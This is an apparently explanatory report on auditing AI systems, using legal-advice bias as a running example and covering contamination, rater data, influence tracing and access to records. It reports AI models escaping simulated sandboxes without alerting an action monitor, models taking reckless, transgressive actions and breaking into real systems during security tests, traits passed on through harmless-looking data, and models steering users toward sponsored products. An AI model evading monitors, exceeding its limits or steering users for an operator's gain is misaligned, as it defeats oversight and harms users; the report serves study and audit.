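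OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become less informative as models improve. Better basic training helps models solve problems without writing out the steps, and reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what they write. AISI had foreseen some of this in a May 2026 report on how oversight might erode, based partly on 25 expert interviews. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties oversight depends on had weakened faster than they expected.

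Monitoring a model's actions without its reasoning isn't a safe alternative. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

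AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour requires long reasoning. But hidden steering requires very little reasoning, because the system has already determined that either answer is defensible and only has to pick one. Visible reasoning will therefore probably help an auditor less here than it would in catching a model that plans a complicated fraud.

### A cause is not a verdict

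An auditor with full access can change the model's internals as well as read them. Suppose the system favours employers in 58 per cent of close cases, and the auditor finds a feature that is active when the client is an employer. Suppressing that feature lowers the rate to 50 per cent. If suppressing random features of similar strength has no such effect, the auditor has good evidence that this feature influences the advice.

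This result doesn't show that 50 per cent is the correct rate. The feature may represent a bias, or it may represent a legal consideration, such as a rule that employers may protect their trade secrets. It may well represent both, and suppressing it would then remove some of the legal reasoning along with the bias. The auditor has learned how the system behaves without the feature, but still needs a lawyer to judge whether the advice improved.

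The same is true of a single memo. A lawyer who is paid to argue that a ban is void may still be right. If the internals show that the client's identity tipped the system towards its answer, the company has reason to seek a second opinion, but that opinion could confirm the answer. A system whose internals show no trace of favouritism could also have misread the statute.

Examining a model's internals works better for factual questions about the system. Anthropic, for example, reports that its Mythos 5 model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. This evidence helps distinguish a knowing violation from a misunderstanding, which the action alone might not do. But people first had to decide what counted as a transgression, and on contested questions they disagree about that.

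The internals also don't usually show how a tilt got there. The feature could look the same whether the developer rewarded answers that pleased employers or the model learned it from thousands of law-firm newsletters written mostly by firms that act for employers.

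## What training data and development records add

When an auditor finds that the memo system leans towards employers, the client will want to know why, because the cause determines whether the developer has to change the training data or the rewards. The auditor can look for the cause in the training data and development records. These also help to show whether the system's good test results can be trusted.

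### Had the model already seen the test?

A model that met a test question during training may remember the answer, and its score will then overstate how well it handles a new client's problem. Researchers call this contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact contamination, where the training data contains copies of test questions, from domain-level contamination, where it contains similar questions from the same source. For example, a model that trains on half of a bar exam's question bank has learned the examiners' habits even if all the test questions come from the other half.

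An auditor who has the training data can search it for copies of the test questions, usually by cutting each question into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and looking for those runs in the training text. Suppose the search finds 300 of 1,000 questions, and the model gets 90 per cent of those right but only 70 per cent of the rest. Its overall score of 76 per cent then probably overstates its ability. But the copied questions may be easier, so the auditor should also give the test to a model that never saw them. If that model also scores 20 points higher on those 300 questions than on the rest, memory isn't needed to explain the gap.

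The search misses paraphrases and translations, and it raises false alarms because thousands of web pages quote the same statutes. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that developers who try to keep tests out of their data can also fail, because people quickly copy new tests into forums and other datasets. It cites the case of Meta's model Llama 2, for which over 16 per cent of MMLU, a popular exam-style test, was significantly contaminated.

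Outsiders seldom have a commercial model's training data, and *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this leaves them few ways to measure contamination. One indirect method is to test whether the model can pick out a problem's original wording from paraphrases. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) did this with SARA, a set of 376 US tax problems. They first showed a model four machine-written paraphrases of a problem, plus "none of the above", to find out which positions it rarely picked. They then put the original wording in one of those positions and asked the model to identify it.

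Suppose a model picks option D 10 per cent of the time when D is a paraphrase, and 55 per cent of the time when D is the original. The measure of contamination is kappa again, with the 10 per cent as the rate expected by chance:

κ = (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.5.

A model might also pick the original because a human wrote it and it reads differently from the paraphrases. An auditor could check this by running the quiz on problems written after the model's training ended.

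Kordjamshidi and colleagues also altered amounts in the taxpayers' cases by up to 30 per cent, changed figures in the tax rules, and used a logic program to work out the new answers. Remembering the original answers doesn't help with the changed problems. They conclude that contamination partly inflates language models' scores and that the models are unstable under such changes. The changes may also have made some problems harder, since a higher salary can bring a different tax rule into play, so a drop in score doesn't measure memorization alone.

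A model can already know the material in a test without relying on that knowledge to answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) used a test in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks which of five holdings belongs to the case it cites. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But when the researchers replaced the case names and citations in the passages with invented ones, the scores of the study's specialised decision models fell by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. These models recognised many of the cases but relied little on recognising them. A legal adviser ought to know real cases, so the concern for an auditor is a score that falls sharply when the names change.

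Auditors can avoid most of these problems by using cases decided after the training data's cutoff date, if they know that date. The date a developer publishes may apply only to the main training run, and later rounds may have used newer text. Development records would give a cutoff date for each round.

### Whose judgements the model learned

After a model has learned from ordinary text, developers usually train it further on ratings of its answers by people or AI graders, and the model learns the raters' preferences. OpenAI disclosed in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that about 40 contractors had done this work, that most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that they agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. An auditor of legal advice would want at least this much detail, and would also want to know how many of the raters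 were lawyers and whom those lawyers usually represent.

The graders' instructions matter as much as the graders. Suppose they include the line "where the law is unclear, prefer the more cautious answer". For a company that wants to hire the engineer, the cautious answer is not to, which suits the engineer's former employer. Thousands of ratings under this neutral-sounding rule could tilt the system's advice towards former employers without anyone intending it. An auditor who sees the instruction can test for this by also asking for advice on behalf of the former employer. The system should warn that client against suing if caution is the cause, but not if it simply favours former employers.

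Some developers publish rules of conduct for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, in which they say what they want from the system. An auditor can test the system against these rules without special access, but needs a sample of the graders' ratings to see how they applied the rules to a difficult contract. If graders saw 1,000 pairs of defensible answers and preferred the one that favoured the employer in 650, the ratings are a likely source of the system's tilt towards employers, though the graders may have had good legal reasons for some of those choices.

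An auditor could not read every record. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's contractors had 133 million chats with its models in the eleven months to April 2026. The auditor would have to randomly sample the chats about the relevant area of law.

### What the model read

To find out which interests dominate the training data, an auditor can take a random sample of documents on a subject and record who wrote each one, when, and about which jurisdiction. The auditor also needs to know how often the developer used each document, because developers often repeat sources they consider good. In this invented sample of 1,000 documents of equal length about contracts that ban work for a competitor, the raw count is misleading:

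| Source | Documents | Times used | Share of what the model read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletters from employers' law firms | 500 | 1 | 31% |
| Court rulings | 300 | 3 | 56% |
| Articles by employees' lawyers and unions | 200 | 1 | 13% |

Even the last column doesn't show what the model learned. A few clear rulings may outweigh hundreds of newsletters, and the later training on ratings may have reversed the effect of both. The count gives the auditor a suspicion to test. If the product looks up documents when it answers, the auditor can test this easily by removing the newsletters from the product's library, asking for the same memos and seeing whether the tilt shrinks. If the model absorbed the newsletters in training, somebody would have to retrain it, or at least a smaller model, without them.

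Auditors also need to know how much of the training data covers each jurisdiction. California refuses to enforce nearly all contracts of this kind, while Ohio enforces many of them. A model trained on far more text about California may confidently give an Ohio company the wrong advice. An auditor who knows the proportions can direct more test questions at the states that the data includes less about.

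The auditor should also avoid drawing the test from the same material as the training data. Casper and colleagues warn that test data can reinforce a bias in a dataset. If employers' lawyers wrote both the newsletters in the training data and the reference answers in the test, a memo biased toward employers would score well.

### Tracing one answer to its sources

The easiest way to trace an answer to training data is to search the data for the same wording. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit that publishes its models' training data, released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of words of that data within seconds for passages that also appear in a model's answer. If a memo repeats a sentence from a 2015 newsletter about a rule that has since changed, the auditor has found a plausible source for the error. The match doesn't prove that the model took the sentence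 from there, and an answer worded differently from its source may have no match.

Influence functions aim at causes. They estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training:

influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document).

Here L measures how unlikely a text is under the model, ∇L lists how much L changes with each of the model's weights, and H describes how sensitive the training result is to changes in those weights. Roughly, a document is influential if learning it pushes the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. The exact calculation is far too large for a language model, so researchers approximate it, as Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

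In 2024 Ruis and colleagues used such a method to rank five million training documents by their influence on a model's answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical reasoning, they usually showed how to do that type of calculation without containing the answer, and the same documents influenced the answers to many questions. If legal reasoning is similar, an auditor could trace a wrong filing deadline to a particular web page but would find it much harder to trace the judgement that the engineer's contract resembles the one in the 2019 case. Where 10,000 newsletters each contribute a little to a tilt in the model's advice, none will rank near the top, so the auditor should add up the influence of each type of source.

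### Data that looks harmless

An auditor who reads the training data may not be able to see a problem in it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in a 2025 paper on what they call subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that contained anything else. They then trained another copy of the original model on those sequences. The training raised how often the copy named "owl" as its favourite animal from about 12 per cent of the time to more than 60 per cent.

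The researchers got a similar result with a model they had trained to behave badly. Its numbers passed on the bad behaviour even after the researchers filtered out those with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Neither people nor AI classifiers could find the trait in the data.

The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model and mostly vanished when they didn't. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain this. If two models start from the same weights, a small enough step of training the second on the first's output will move it towards the first, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about. The experiments mostly involved crude traits and narrow training, so they don't show how much a legal bias would spread through an ordinary training run.

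The origin of training data matters as much to an auditor as its content. A developer might train a new legal model on contract summaries that an older model wrote. The summaries could be accurate and balanced, yet still pass on the older model's bias towards employers in a way that nobody would find by reading them. But if the records show which model wrote the summaries, and that both models were built from the same base model, the auditor can test the older model for the bias.

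### When somebody pays for the answer

A tilt can also come from the business that runs the system. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning at a rate of about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that, as of May, the main platforms' official documentation described clearly labelled advertising units. A label makes an advertisement next to the memo easy to spot, but it would be much harder to notice that the memo recommends hiring outside lawyers because the operator gets a referral fee from them.

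Models will go along with such arrangements. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier experiment in which the operator's instructions gently steered 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. The new study repeated the test on ten open models and two from OpenAI, and also tested requests that a user could add. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for the open models, and to zero for OpenAI's. That is encouraging for people who book flights, since they can compare prices in a table, but the company with the legal memo has no similar figure to compare.

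People respond to this kind of selling. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two preregistered experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 people chose an eBook from a selection that included randomly chosen sponsored titles. Many more people chose a sponsored title when a chatbot actively promoted it than when it had the usual placement in search results. But when offered a dollar in place of the book, people in the chatbot group were not significantly less likely to keep it than those in the search group, so the study didn't establish that the persuasion left people with books they valued less.

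An output-only audit can reveal odd recommendations but not who, if anyone, paid for them. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues collected 1,536 answers to product questions. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79 per cent of the answers in which it recommended products, compared with 7 per cent for Google's Gemini and 2 per cent for the AI summaries in Google Search. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. Wording such as "I would buy this one" may be persuasive, but it could come from a style of writing as easily as from a commercial deal.

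With the operator's records, the auditor can list who pays the operator and for what, then read the instructions the operator gives the model. Suppose one line of those instructions mentions partner law firms. The auditor asks 200 questions with the line and 200 without it, and the system recommends outside lawyers in 70 answers with the line and 40 without it. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The auditor needs no outside baseline for this test, because it compares the system with and without the line. If the developer trained the preference into the model, the auditor has no line to delete and has to find out whether the training rewarded clicks, sales or referrals.

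### What METR learned from private records

Private records changed the auditors' view in a recent AI safety review. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models, reviewed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

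The headline verdict stayed the same, but the reasons for it changed, which affects how long the verdict will last. A reader of the public report might have expected good monitoring to keep the risk low as the models improved. If the risk is low because the models' ability is limited, the next model could raise it.

METR got further access for a second review, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just under two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Nothing in the public statement was false, but a reader would hardly have guessed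 how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low and adds that the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Preparing records for an outsider can itself reveal problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems, and had found three. While assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

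### Who can demand the records

An independent auditor usually has no legal right to see training data or development records. In the European Union, public authorities will have that right for systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, which include those used to assess whether a person is creditworthy and those that help a court research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The supervising authority can get full access to the documentation and to the data the provider used for training and testing. It can see the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies and other tests have failed to settle the matter. The lender withheld its risk score from Coots and colleagues, so a supervisor with these powers would be better placed than they were.

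The duties that these powers enforce have not started. Nagl notes that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list. AI systems that are part of regulated products have until August 2028. The list covers a loan to a person and a memo that a judge's staff request from an AI system, but generally not a memo for a company or a rent brief for a council.

People affected by an automated decision have a narrower right under EU data protection law. An Austrian couldn't get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check, and in 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. If the company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to the authority or court, which decides what the person may see.

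Elsewhere, access mostly depends on contracts. A hospital or law firm that buys an AI system can insist on training dates, a list of the operator's paying partners, notice of changes and a right to send in auditors, but it has to do so before it signs. Many vendors build their products on another company's model and can't hand over records they have never seen, so the buyer may need the vendor to obtain the same promises from the model's developer. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, whom it doesn't. Contracts help external auditors, but not third-party auditors such as journalists and campaigners.

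A lawsuit can give access to records that no contract covers. In the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The New York Times used this procedure in its copyright case against OpenAI, and its lawyers searched the training data on machines that OpenAI provided. A new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order disclosure once a claimant has a plausible case. It covers injuries, such as those from a wrong prescription, but not a purely financial loss from a bad memo. Courts help only after something has gone wrong, and a confidentiality order may stop the lawyers from sharing what they find.

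### Objections and supervised access

Besides trade secrets, developers worry about personal data and the security of their systems. Graders' instructions raise little concern on either count, because they contain hardly any personal data and an auditor can read them without a copy of the model. The graders' chats and clients' questions are more sensitive, but an auditor can work from a sample with the names removed. The supervised access that Casper and colleagues propose would ease the worry about trade secrets, unless the auditor publishes all the records or soon goes to work for a competitor.

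In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same internal access as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the terms. The arrangement shows that close access is practical for a rich company and a specialist auditor, but a small state office like Utah's could hardly station six experts at every vendor.

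An auditor working on the developer's machines may lose work. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News told the court that they had put in more than 150 hours of work when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their search results. An auditor should keep a separate log of every search. The developer may also be able to see what the auditor is looking for, which is a problem if the auditor suspects deliberate steering.

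Supervised access shifts the dispute from what auditors may read to what they may publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still give its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. In an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions against four criteria.

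Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, but points out that readers who get only a verdict can't tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. This matters more for legal and policy advice, where the auditor's own views on employers or rents could affect the verdict.

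The terms of publication are worth settling before an audit starts. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it had the right to veto the entire review. Under a contract like that, if no report is published, outsiders can't tell whether the auditor found nothing or the developer blocked the findings.
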